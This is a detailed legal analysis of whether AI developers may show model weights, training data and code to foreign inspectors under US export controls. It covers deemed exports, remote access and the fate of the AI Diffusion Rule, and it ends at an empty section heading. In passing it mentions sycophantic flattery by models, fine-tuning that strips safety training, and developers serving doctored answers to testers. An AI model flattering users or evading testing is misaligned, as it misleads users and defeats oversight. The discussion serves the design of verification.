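# Can AI developers lawfully show model weights and training data to foreign inspectors? Export controls and data localization law in the United States, China and Europe

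## What inspectors would need to see, and which laws apply

Companies that build the most capable AI models often let outsiders, some of them foreign, test the models before release. Researchers who study international agreements on AI propose going further, with inspections in which officials of another country or an international body would check what a company has built and how. Either way, a foreigner sees something the company normally guards closely, whether the model itself, its training data, or the programs that produced it.

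Even if an American company is willing to let a British government team examine its newest model, or a Chinese company is willing to admit inspectors under a treaty, the law may forbid it. A company can agree to reveal its own trade secrets, usually in return for a signed promise of confidentiality. But it cannot waive interests that belong to others, such as a government's interest in keeping a dangerous capability at home, or the privacy of people whose messages ended up in the training data. Laws in the United States, China and Europe protect those interests. Whether those laws prohibit an inspection depends on what the inspector sees, how, and on whose behalf.

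### What weights, training data and source code reveal

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them, the model's architecture (the plan by which the numbers combine) and enough computing power can run a copy without the developer's help, and can retrain it for uses the developer had ruled out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) cites experiments in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures built into large language models.

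The same property makes weights valuable to an inspector. An inspector can retrain the model a little to find out whether it still has a dangerous ability that safety training suppressed. They can also trace the model's internal calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, which is far more efficient than guessing. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. An auditor who can only chat with the model may look for flattery of conservative or liberal users, but finding none proves little. With access to the model's internal state, the auditor may check whether it represents the user's politics at all. If it does not, that is much stronger evidence that the model will not pander to users' political views.

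Training data are the text, images and other records from which the model learned, including data that the developer bought, commissioned or collected from users. They give an inspector clues to what the model may have learned, including things the inspector would not have thought to test for. Audits of widely used public datasets have found hateful material and images of child abuse that earlier users had overlooked. An inspector can also look for signs that someone planted records to corrupt the model.

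Evaluators do not always need to see the training data itself. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, the developer names the topics and websites it excluded. At the middle level, it adds figures, such as the share of the data with both civilian and military uses and an estimate of how much of it the filters missed. At the highest level, the developer gives a full account of how it gathered and filtered the data, and the evaluator may run controlled searches on the datasets. The difference matters for laws that protect personal data, since a percentage usually reveals nothing about any one person.

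Source code here means the programs that train and run the model, with their settings. It shows an inspector how the developer made the model and saves a great deal of work, because developers may spend weeks or months finding settings under which retraining goes well. But an inspector can also learn from the code how to make the next model, which isn't possible from the weights alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the general point that, leaving aside the cost, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

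### Why verification proposals ask for so much

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, explains why inspectors could not rely on testing the finished product alone. Testing public products misses whatever a company or state runs in private. A dishonest developer might also recognise the testers by their questions or internet addresses and give them doctored answers, although the paper says this may be hard to do. And some rules would concern a model's history, such as whether its developer trained it with certain safeguards, which its behaviour may not reveal. According to the paper, inspectors would verify very different rules in much the same way, by establishing which models, data and code someone used and then running tests on them.

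Satellite images can show roughly how large a data centre is, but they cannot distinguish a forbidden training run from a permitted one, because the same chips can serve many purposes. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) therefore include visits to AI developers among their ten methods, with interviews, audits of training records and possibly a review of code. They expect some governments to find such visits intrusive, and suggest that inspectors might get enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run but not enough to see what the developer is working on.

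Inspections raise a problem familiar from arms control, which *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the transparency-security tradeoff. A state has to reveal information to show that it is keeping an agreement, but it also tries to withhold information that an adversary could exploit. For example, an inspector who visits a military base to check its nuclear weapons may also learn where the base is vulnerable.

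In their account, how much the two aims conflict depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the inspection reveals beyond what the agreement requires, and how much the other side's spies already know. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the apparatus that protected his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification protocol, and one main reason is that effective checks would extend to the civilian biotechnology industry and its trade secrets. But a method that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might involve no tradeoff.

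Harack and colleagues are optimistic about inspections of AI hardware. An inspector who walks through a data centre can see the layout, machines and cables, which is most of what the inspection requires, and American and Soviet inspectors carried out far more sensitive visits under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. There is less reason for optimism about weights and code, because the file to be inspected is often itself the secret. The risk of disclosure therefore depends on how the inspector is given access to it.

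### Four forms of access

Evaluators usually sort access by depth. With black-box access they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs; white-box access opens up its inner workings, grey-box access opens them in part, and "outside-the-box" access covers the training data, code and documents around the model. This scale measures how much an inspector can learn. A legal analysis also needs to know where the weights are and what passes to the inspector, which gives a different division:

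- Receiving a copy. The inspector takes the weights, data or code away and works on them elsewhere. No other form gives an inspector as much freedom, and after the handover the developer has to rely on the inspector's honesty and security.
- Examining the model on the developer's premises. The inspector comes to the developer and works there, on machines that the developer controls. The files stay put, but the inspector leaves with whatever he or she has understood and remembered.
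- Sending queries over the internet. The model runs on the developer's servers, the inspector sends it inputs from anywhere in the world, and only the answers travel back.
- Running tests in a sealed computing environment. Both sides approve the test program beforehand, it runs where neither can see the other's secrets, and only the result comes out.

The third form is by far the most common. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access is often limited to black-box queries and depends on the developer's discretion. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues wrote their taxonomy to fill that gap.

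On-site inspection is newer in AI than in some other industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four private evaluators would work inside the company. Transluce, one of the four, is sending staff for six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Apollo Research, another of the four, is sending a team of six for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo had argued in September, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development.

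Simple sealed environments exist, but in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state trying to break in.

The boundaries between these forms of access are not firm. Developers can let a remote evaluator retrain the model or run almost any analysis on its inner workings without letting the evaluator copy the weights, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. An evaluator may still be able to work out details of the model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and certain products of weights and internal signals might allow someone to reconstruct the weights themselves. Conversely, a small sample of the weights would probably reveal very little. Casper and colleagues conclude that a ban on sharing weights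 is neither necessary nor sufficient to keep a system from being rebuilt. So a developer who can truthfully say that the weights never left its servers has answered an important question, but an export official might raise others.

### Who the inspector is

"Foreign inspector" covers people in different legal positions. The best-known example is a foreign government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, mostly American ones, by agreement with their developers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named AISI and its American counterpart among the testers of its models, and said outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as near-final ones. This testing is friendly and voluntary, but its results go to officials of another state, and British testing has been in dispute since the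 June 2026 order against Anthropic.

A treaty body would act for many states. None yet inspects AI models, and most proposals borrow from the IAEA or the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Unlike a British team, such a body would have staff from many countries, possibly including rivals of the country under inspection. A rule that depends on the recipient's nationality might therefore admit some of its inspectors and exclude others.

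A foreign private evaluator is a company or non-profit organisation that works under a contract with the developer. It does not act under a treaty, and its promise of confidentiality to the developer does not bind the developer's government. The last kind of inspector is a foreign national on a domestic team, such as an Indian citizen who works for an evaluator in California. American export law can treat what she sees in the office as an export to India, so an inspection may raise export-control questions even if nothing crosses a border.

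### Three families of law, and what a licence does

Baker and colleagues want verification to protect company secrets, state secrets and the privacy of people whose details appear in AI datasets. The company can waive protection of its own secrets. Three kinds of law apply to the rest, and each protects something different.

Export controls restrict what people may send or show to foreigners because of what the recipients could do with it. Model weights may therefore be controlled if a foreign army could use the model, even if they contain no personal information. Data localization laws require data to stay in the country or meet set conditions before it leaves. They protect information about people and, notably in China, information that bears on the state and the economy. These laws apply mainly to training data. A collection of customer conversations, for example, may have to meet strict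 conditions before it is sent abroad, even if it has no military use.

Secrecy law protects particular information, such as the design of a nuclear weapon, from anyone without permission to know it, at home or abroad. It can apply to AI testing because an evaluator checking whether a model can help build a weapon must be able to recognise a correct answer. The test or the model's replies may therefore contain sensitive information even if the material the developer meant to show does not.

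A single visit can involve all three. For example, a British team at an American developer might retrain a model, ask it questions about weapons, and then search a sample of conversations with European users. Permission for one activity would not automatically cover the other two, and the team might have to deal with a different authority for each.

Permission usually takes the form of a licence, which officially authorises an act that would otherwise be unlawful. A licence typically specifies the item, the recipient and the purpose, and it may carry conditions, for example that the recipient keep no copy. A developer who needs a licence must wait until the authority grants one, whereas a prohibited activity stays unlawful until someone changes the rule or adds an exception. This difference matters a great deal for an international agreement, because a government that has promised to admit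 inspectors can grant them licences under its existing law but might need its legislature to change a prohibition. If an authority refuses nearly every application, however, a licence requirement works much like a prohibition in practice.

Even an authority willing to grant a licence needs time to do so, and evaluators get little time with a model. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, while the European Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A licence that took two months would arrive after either period had ended, unless the developer applied well before the model was ready or the licence covered a series of models in advance.

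## When showing a model to a foreigner counts as an export under US law

Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), showing technical information to a foreigner can be an export even if nothing leaves the building. The EAR cover civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

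The government first used these rules to control access to an AI model in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its newest models. Lawyers have argued since then about whether letting a foreigner query a model is an export. If it is, BIS can control even remote queries, the most common form of outside testing.

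### Why an export may still need no licence

Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the part of the EAR that defines export and release, all items in the United States and all items of American origin anywhere are "subject to the EAR", with some exceptions. The weights of an American model are therefore subject to the EAR on a server in Oregon, and so is a copy sent to London.

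But "subject to the EAR" means only that BIS has jurisdiction. Other provisions determine whether an export needs a licence, usually based on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a control list that gives each kind of controlled item a code. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classed as EAR99, and exporters can send them to most countries without a licence. In January 2025 BIS added an entry, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful models. It never enforced the entry and removed it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

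BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without a published rule. Anthropic received one. A developer without such a letter could probably show its weights to the British government without a licence, even if the visit counted as an export. The definitions matter once BIS has imposed a licence requirement, because they determine how much it covers.

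### Whether weights are technology or software

The programs that train and run a model are plainly software. The EAR defines software as one or more programs, which are sequences of instructions that a computer can carry out. A program can take the form of source code, which programmers write and read, or object code, which the machine executes.

Technology is information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, whether written or spoken. The statute uses the word "necessary", while *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the EAR's word as "required". The EAR uses both words. Its general definition uses "necessary", but many entries on the control list cover only "required" technology, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for the performance that led BIS to control the item. Under either test, someone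 has to identify the item that the information helps to make or use.

Weights fit neither category perfectly, since they are numbers, not instructions. BIS placed ECCN 4E091 in the part of its list reserved for technology (the "E" in the code), and most commentators also treat weights as technology. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls them "the actual technology item itself" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, about one of the two Anthropic models, agrees that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology.

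Whether weights count as technology or object code matters because the EAR treat object code more leniently when a foreigner sees it inside the United States. A developer could argue that weights resemble object code because machines use them and people can't understand them by reading them. BIS's own classification of weights, which it has since withdrawn, counts against this argument.

### What "export" and "release" mean

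Section 734.13 of the EAR covers two relevant kinds of export. The first is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner", which includes carrying a laptop onto a flight abroad. The second, called a deemed export, is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. This doesn't include object code, so giving a foreign visitor in California a program in that form is not a deemed export, though sending the same file to London would be an actual export.

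Section 734.15 defines "release" to cover conversations, written exchanges, and "visual or other inspection by a foreign person" that reveals technology or source code. Letting a foreign official look at a developer's code can therefore be a release, even if the official takes no copy. But the inspection has to reveal something. When BIS adopted the present wording in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), it explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, as the Harvard Law Review essay recounts.

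Anyone who uses a password or decryption key to release technology needs the same permission as they would to export it. Handing over the password or key also requires permission if the person doing so knows that an unauthorised release will follow.

The rules still apply after an item leaves the United States. If AISI received weights in London and showed them to an employee who was an Indian citizen, that could be a "deemed reexport" to India. BIS allows several exceptions. One applies if AISI may lawfully hold the weights and knows that exporting them to India would not need a licence. Another covers permanent and regular employees whom the employer has screened for ties to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. This second exception may suit a national institute better than a treaty body if governments lend the treaty body inspectors for a single visit.

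BIS announced further amendments to this part of the EAR in November 2026. None of the changes it summarised alters the meaning of "export" or "release".

### Who counts as a foreign person

American citizens, permanent residents (green card holders), refugees and people with asylum are not foreign persons, but almost everyone else is. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* mention tourists, students, technical experts and diplomats among those the rule covers. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports*, a guide for its researchers, also counts international organisations, foreign governments and their agencies as foreign persons. AISI is therefore a foreign person, and an international inspectorate would be one too.

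A deemed export is treated as an export to the country of the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An inspector born in China who later became British counts as British, unless she has since acquired permanent residence somewhere else. The State Department's separate rules on weapons are stricter because a person's country of birth also counts. So BIS might allow an inspector's visit that the State Department would refuse.

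### What falls outside the rules

Published information is not subject to the EAR. Section 734.7 covers technology and software that anyone can obtain and share without restriction, including through a public website. A developer that has posted a model's weights for anyone to download can normally show them to a foreign inspector without asking BIS. BIS explained in 2016 that copyright does not count as a restriction for this purpose.

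The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exclusion because its models were widely available. That seems doubtful for the weights, because the public could get answers from the models but could not download them. A developer that keeps its weights proprietary also cannot rely on the exclusion for fundamental research, which covers only results that the researchers intend to publish.

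Most training data probably fall outside the EAR too. Pages copied from public websites are already published, and BIS states that information that does not meet the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR. Customer conversations about holidays and homework, for example, are not necessary to develop or produce anything on the control list, though a private dataset of chip designs might be. Privacy law is therefore likely to cause more trouble than export law for an inspector who wants to search ordinary training data.

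Under section 734.18, sending, taking or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if the data are end-to-end encrypted. They must stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party may have the means to decrypt them. The encryption must meet a US government standard or be equally effective, and nobody may intentionally store the file in a country under a US arms embargo. Having access to the encrypted file does not count as a release.

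### Whether remote use of a model is an export

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might try to control: the weights, the dangerous content that a model can produce, and any access to the running model. A control on weights fits existing law best, but it would not affect ordinary users, since the weights never leave the developer's servers. It would affect the developer's own foreign employees. To stop foreigners from using a model remotely, the government needs an argument about access, which runs roughly as follows:

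1. The model is technology subject to the EAR.
2. When a foreign person sends the model a prompt and receives an answer, the developer releases that technology to the person or transmits it abroad.
3. Releasing technology to a foreign person, or transmitting it abroad, is an export.
4. Therefore a developer that lets a foreign person use the model exports it.

The third step only restates the definitions. The first two are problematic because "the model" can mean different things. If it means the weights, the first step is fairly safe, but the second is hard to defend because the user never sees them. If it means the model's capabilities, the user does receive some of them, but it is much less clear that a capability is "technology". In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) asks whether the export is the weights, the act of running the model, or the capability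 itself.

Mayer Brown observes that the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996. The letter to Anthropic also did not identify any controlled item that the two models were necessary to develop, produce or use.

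The second step faces several objections. In 2016 BIS said that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not "reveal" the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay applies this to chatbots, whose users send and receive text but never see the weights, architecture or source code.

BIS has also long taken the position that cloud services are not exports. Mayer Brown cites BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which the industry relied on and BIS still had on its website in June 2026. Under the resulting position, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company could host software on an American server and let foreigners use it, provided that they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A model that runs on its developer's servers looks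 very similar to such software. However, an advisory opinion is weaker than a regulation, and BIS could change its position.

Another objection is based on the wording of the EAR. For certain encryption software, "export" expressly includes making the software available for transfer to people abroad. The general definition of export contains nothing similar, though BIS evidently could have included it. Even the encryption rule does not cover people who can use the program but cannot obtain it.

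The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as China's DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. If enough answers let a rival reproduce much of what a model can do, it seems artificial to say that the developer has revealed nothing.

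The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the possibility of distillation does not turn a chat with a model into a release of the model. It compares the chat to object code, which the EAR exclude from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it through a slow and difficult process. The comparison works well for foreigners in the United States. It is weaker for users abroad, because sending them object code would be an export. For those users, the developer has to rely on the simpler argument that no part of the model crosses the border.

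Distillation also requires many queries. The risk of it might justify limiting how many queries a foreign customer can make, but it is a poor reason to treat an inspector's first query as an export. A developer can cap the number of queries and forbid an evaluator to train on the answers.

The government could cite BIS's rule on software keys, which controls a licence key in the same way as the software it unlocks. An evaluator's login to a hosted model somewhat resembles one. But if every login counted, BIS's position on cloud services would have covered almost nobody, since most customers of a hosted service must log in. Treasury sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services, but they rest on a different statute, and the Harvard Law Review essay doubts that the Commerce Department can simply adopt the Treasury's reading.

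Under the present text, the objectors' argument about access is stronger. The argument about outputs is more promising for the government, because a user clearly receives each answer. Rozenshtein thinks an answer may itself be technology if it contains information necessary to use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. But that theory covers only particular answers, so to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that the developer's filters cannot stop the dangerous ones. An answer that only repeats published facts would presumably fall outside the EAR. Tests that deliberately seek weapons information are harder to classify, and other secrecy rules also apply to them.

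### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would remove much of the doubt by amending the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post from a company that sells computing infrastructure. The bill was still pending at the end of June, when Mayer Brown cited it as evidence that BIS does not yet have this power.

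That evidence is only suggestive. One chamber's vote in 2026 does not settle what Congress meant in 2018, and members sometimes vote for a bill to remove doubt about a power without being sure that it is missing. If the bill became law, an evaluator abroad could no longer rely on the point that remote use is not an export. BIS would still have to decide which models and users needed a licence.

In November 2026 BIS restricted one kind of remote computing without waiting for the bill. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity, or roughly 750 Nvidia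 H100 chips. The licence requirement applies to the movement of the chips, so BIS did not have to classify remote use as an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud services without overturning it. An inspector who sends test questions to a model would rarely need close to that much computing power.

### Five inspections

BIS may tell a developer that every export of a model to a foreign person needs a licence, as the Commerce Department told Anthropic. In that case, an inspection needs a licence if it meets the legal definition of an export to a foreign person.

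If a British official visits the developer in San Francisco and runs programs to analyse the weights, that is "other inspection" in the ordinary sense of the words. If the inspection reveals the technology, the developer has made a deemed export to the United Kingdom and needs a licence, even though the file never moved. A glance at a few rows of the weights would probably reveal too little to count. If an Australian colleague inspected the weights too, the developer would also be exporting to Australia, so a mixed team might need permission for several countries.

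On BIS's traditional view, the developer has not exported the model if the same official stays in London and sends the model questions. The same should hold if she retrains it through the developer's servers, provided she receives neither weights nor code. Only an answer that itself contained controlled technology would be an export. But the Commerce Department took the opposite view in its letter, and a developer that has received such a letter would take a considerable risk by relying on the traditional view without asking BIS first.

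A developer might instead send an encrypted copy of the weights to London. This is not an export if the developer meets the conditions in section 734.18 and keeps the key. An international body could store such a copy in Vienna, perhaps as a record of which model existed on a given date, but this exclusion would not cover a copy stored in Beijing. The exclusion also does not help an inspector who wants to examine the model, because running it normally means decrypting the weights. To give her the key, the developer needs the same permission as it would to send the weights unencrypted.

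The law is least clear when an inspector sees a model's internal activations but not its weights. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes while it processes a particular input. Whether an inspection counts as a release depends on what it reveals, so keeping the weights file closed does not settle the question. A chart showing that the model represents a user's politics reveals something about the model's behaviour but very little about how to build it. Raw activations can reveal how many layers the model has and how wide they are, and a large enough collection might help someone reconstruct part of the weights. A developer would have a stronger legal position if it let the inspector run agreed analyses and see only the results. It can also ask BIS for an advisory opinion, if there is time.

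An individual who holds a green card is not a foreign person. A developer can therefore show the weights in the office to an Indian citizen who has a green card and works for an evaluator in California, without making a deemed export to India. If she works for AISI, her employer is still a foreign person, and a developer that shows her the weights so that she can report on them to AISI may be releasing them to the British government through her. If she takes a copy to London, that is an actual export.

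## The US control on model weights, 2025 to 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created ECCN 4E091, the control list's short-lived entry for model weights. The rule is still useful because it set out in detail which foreigners could hold a copy of an advanced American model and on what conditions. The British government could have received a copy fairly easily. An international inspectorate's ability to receive one would have depended largely on where it was headquartered.

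### Which weights the entry covered

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the entry covered the "parameters" (weights) of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations, which are individual mathematical steps such as multiplications. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

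A technical note gave a formula for the number of operations needed to train a simple network with N parameters. Each item of training data takes about 2N operations to pass through the network and another 4N to work out how the parameters should change, so training on D items takes about 6ND operations. By this formula, a language model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion words or fragments of words.

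Developers often train one model on text generated by another. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the developer also had to count the operations that generated the data. If the generating model's weights were unpublished, the operations that trained it counted too. Without this provision, a developer could have used most of the computation to train one large model, then used its output to train a smaller one just below the threshold.

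BIS treated computing power as a reasonable proxy for what a model can do and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It did not control weaker models because companies already stored their weights worldwide and foreign developers offered similar models.

The entry also exempted published weights, and BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold at the time. Anyone could train a published model further, using up to at least 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations, without making it subject to the control.

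The other exemption was for closed models weaker than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal such weights when better ones were free. A closed model was exempt if its developer had used fewer operations to train it than it would take to match the best published model. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as better models were published in any country. If a Chinese company had published a model as good as the best American ones, the entry would have covered very little.

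The rule also applied to weights trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR, so a French developer might have needed American permission to give its own weights to inspectors in Vienna. But BIS placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or programming interface, so inspectors who only sent queries would have been unaffected.

### Who could receive a copy

The rule required a licence to send covered weights to any country, including close allies. It created an exception, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, for organisations with headquarters in the United States or 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. These organisations could keep the weights in their home country or in most other countries, but not in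 Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

For advanced chips, the rule divided countries into three groups. Listed allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries had a quota, and BIS would refuse nearly all sales to arms-embargoed countries. For weights, the quota group lost most of its advantage over the embargoed group. BIS would review an application under a "presumption of denial" if the recipient had its headquarters outside the listed allies, so a Swiss or Indian institute would have faced the same presumption as a Chinese one. BIS justified this by the damage that a single leak could do, since a terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's full capabilities permanently.

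The exception also set conditions for storage. The facility had to meet the standard the US government sets for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited assessor had to confirm this every year. The server area could not have windows. The weights had to be stored on devices that no other organisation used.

Another condition required the facility to restrict any interface through which someone could extract the weights within six months to a narrow set of functions, such as sending queries or fine-tuning. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so the restriction would have covered any interface that could pass more than about 130 kilobytes a second. Recording a model's internal activations could easily require more than that, so an institute that lawfully held the weights might still have struggled to give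 its own staff free use of them.

In the same rule, BIS also warned cloud companies. If a company rented out computing power to train a covered model for a customer headquartered outside the listed countries, BIS saw a "substantial risk" that the weights would be exported without a licence and that the cloud company would have helped to break the law. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, it had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. The warning did not ban such training, but a company that ignored it would have found it hard to claim later that it was unaware of the risk. A Swiss evaluator that rented American chips to retrain a covered model might have faced the same question.

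### A handover to London, then to an international body

An American developer that sent covered weights to a government institute in London in January 2025 would have needed no licence under the rule. The rule took effect on 13 January, but no one had to comply with it until 15 May.

After that date the developer needs either a licence or an exception. The rule's text, reproduced in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, makes the exception available to "entities" with headquarters in a listed country. It does not exclude governments, although the same rule's exception for chip manufacturing does. The institute can therefore receive the weights without a licence, but from January 2026 it also has to meet the storage conditions. If it can't, the developer can still apply for a licence, and BIS said it would review such applications under a presumption of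 approval.

The developer then wants to give a copy to an international inspectorate. If the inspectorate has its headquarters in Vienna, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the exception does not apply because Austria is not on the list, so the developer needs a licence and faces a presumption of denial. If the inspectorate is in The Hague, like the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the exception applies as it did for the London institute. BIS probably did not have treaty bodies in mind when it wrote the list. The result is the same if the London institute passes on the copy, since the rule also covered transfers between foreign countries.

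Showing the weights to the inspectorate's Chinese staff can count as an export to China, even in The Hague. The rule waived the licence requirement for "permanent regular employees" of organisations with headquarters in a listed country. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff in The Hague could therefore see the weights without a licence, but an official lent by Beijing for a single inspection would need one, which BIS would presumably refuse.

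The storage conditions restrict permanent employees too. Nobody who has worked for the Chinese government, its military or its intelligence services may enter the data centre unescorted. This would probably bar many of the people China would nominate as inspectors from unescorted entry.

Inspection on the developer's premises would have been much simpler. The London institute's permanent staff could have examined the weights in California without a licence. The storage conditions would not have applied either, because they were attached to an exception that the staff would not have needed.

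### How the rule ended

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told enforcement officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it did not formally repeal the rule. Its press release of 13 May, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), announced "a rescission" two days before companies had to comply, but said that BIS still planned to publish a regulation formalising it. The announcement's wording encouraged the mistaken claim, found in many accounts, that the rule ceased to exist that month. A client alert from the law firm Akin Gump is titled *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, and Nvidia called the rule "revoked" in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

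That regulation took another 18 months. BIS sent a final rule to the White House budget office in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In an earlier agenda, the government had said this rule would rescind parts of the Diffusion Rule.

Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the press release. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of the GAO before the rule takes effect. GAO's decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), dealt separately with the planned rescission and the promise not to enforce.

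The GAO found that the rescission was not yet a final action and that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. The Commerce Department had told the GAO that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished repealing it.

The department argued that its promise not to enforce only explained how it would use its discretion. The GAO disagreed, because the announcement suspended the requirements for every company at once. The department itself had said that the announcement had a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". The GAO concluded that the announcement was itself a rule and should have gone to Congress first.

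The GAO can't strike down an agency's decision, so BIS could continue as before. But the finding left companies with some legal risk. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking exports against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. A developer that sent covered weights to Vienna in April 2026 without a licence would have broken a regulation still in force. It could have argued that it had relied on the press release, but a later administration might not have accepted that.

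The entry was also still in force when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. But the letter stopped foreigners from querying a model, which the entry would not have done.

The rule ended on 19 November 2026, when an interim final rule took effect. BIS said this formalised the decision of May 2025. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule removes ECCN 4E091 and several licence exceptions. It keeps the exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips, neither of which covers weights.

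### What covers weights now

BIS has not replaced the entry, so the control list now has no entry specifically for model weights. Unpublished American weights are still subject to the EAR, presumably as EAR99 unless they fit another entry. A developer may still need a licence because of the recipient or the intended use, for example if the recipient is in an embargoed country or plans to use the model for weapons.

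For most inspectors, the current rules are more permissive on paper than the Diffusion Rule. An inspectorate in Vienna no longer faces a presumption of denial, and its host need not keep the weights in a windowless room. But the rules are less predictable, because BIS can impose a new requirement by letter at any time and developers have no list of approved recipients to consult. BIS could also bring back a general control quickly, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts it from the usual duty to propose a rule and invite comments first. BIS relied on that exemption in January 2025.

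### Whether weights need a standing control

The best argument for a permanent control is that weights are easy to copy and very hard to recreate. BIS pointed out that a hostile government might reconstruct a model's architecture or code, but it would need thousands of advanced chips to train equivalent weights. With a leaked copy, it could skip that training, and nobody could reliably get the copy back.

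The Trump administration argued that the Diffusion Rule would burden American companies and had insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Much of that complaint concerned chips, which far more countries want to buy than model weights. It is partly valid for weights too, since an Austrian institute with excellent security would have faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese one.

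A more serious objection to the entry is that it was based on the computing power used to train a model, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is. A developer with a much more efficient training method could have built a model stronger than any the entry covered and sent its weights anywhere without a licence, while a wasteful developer could have needed a licence for a worse model. The case for some published rule therefore seems stronger than the case for this threshold. A rule based on tested capabilities would fit the danger better, but developers would find it harder to know in advance whether it applied to them.

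### The First Amendment objection

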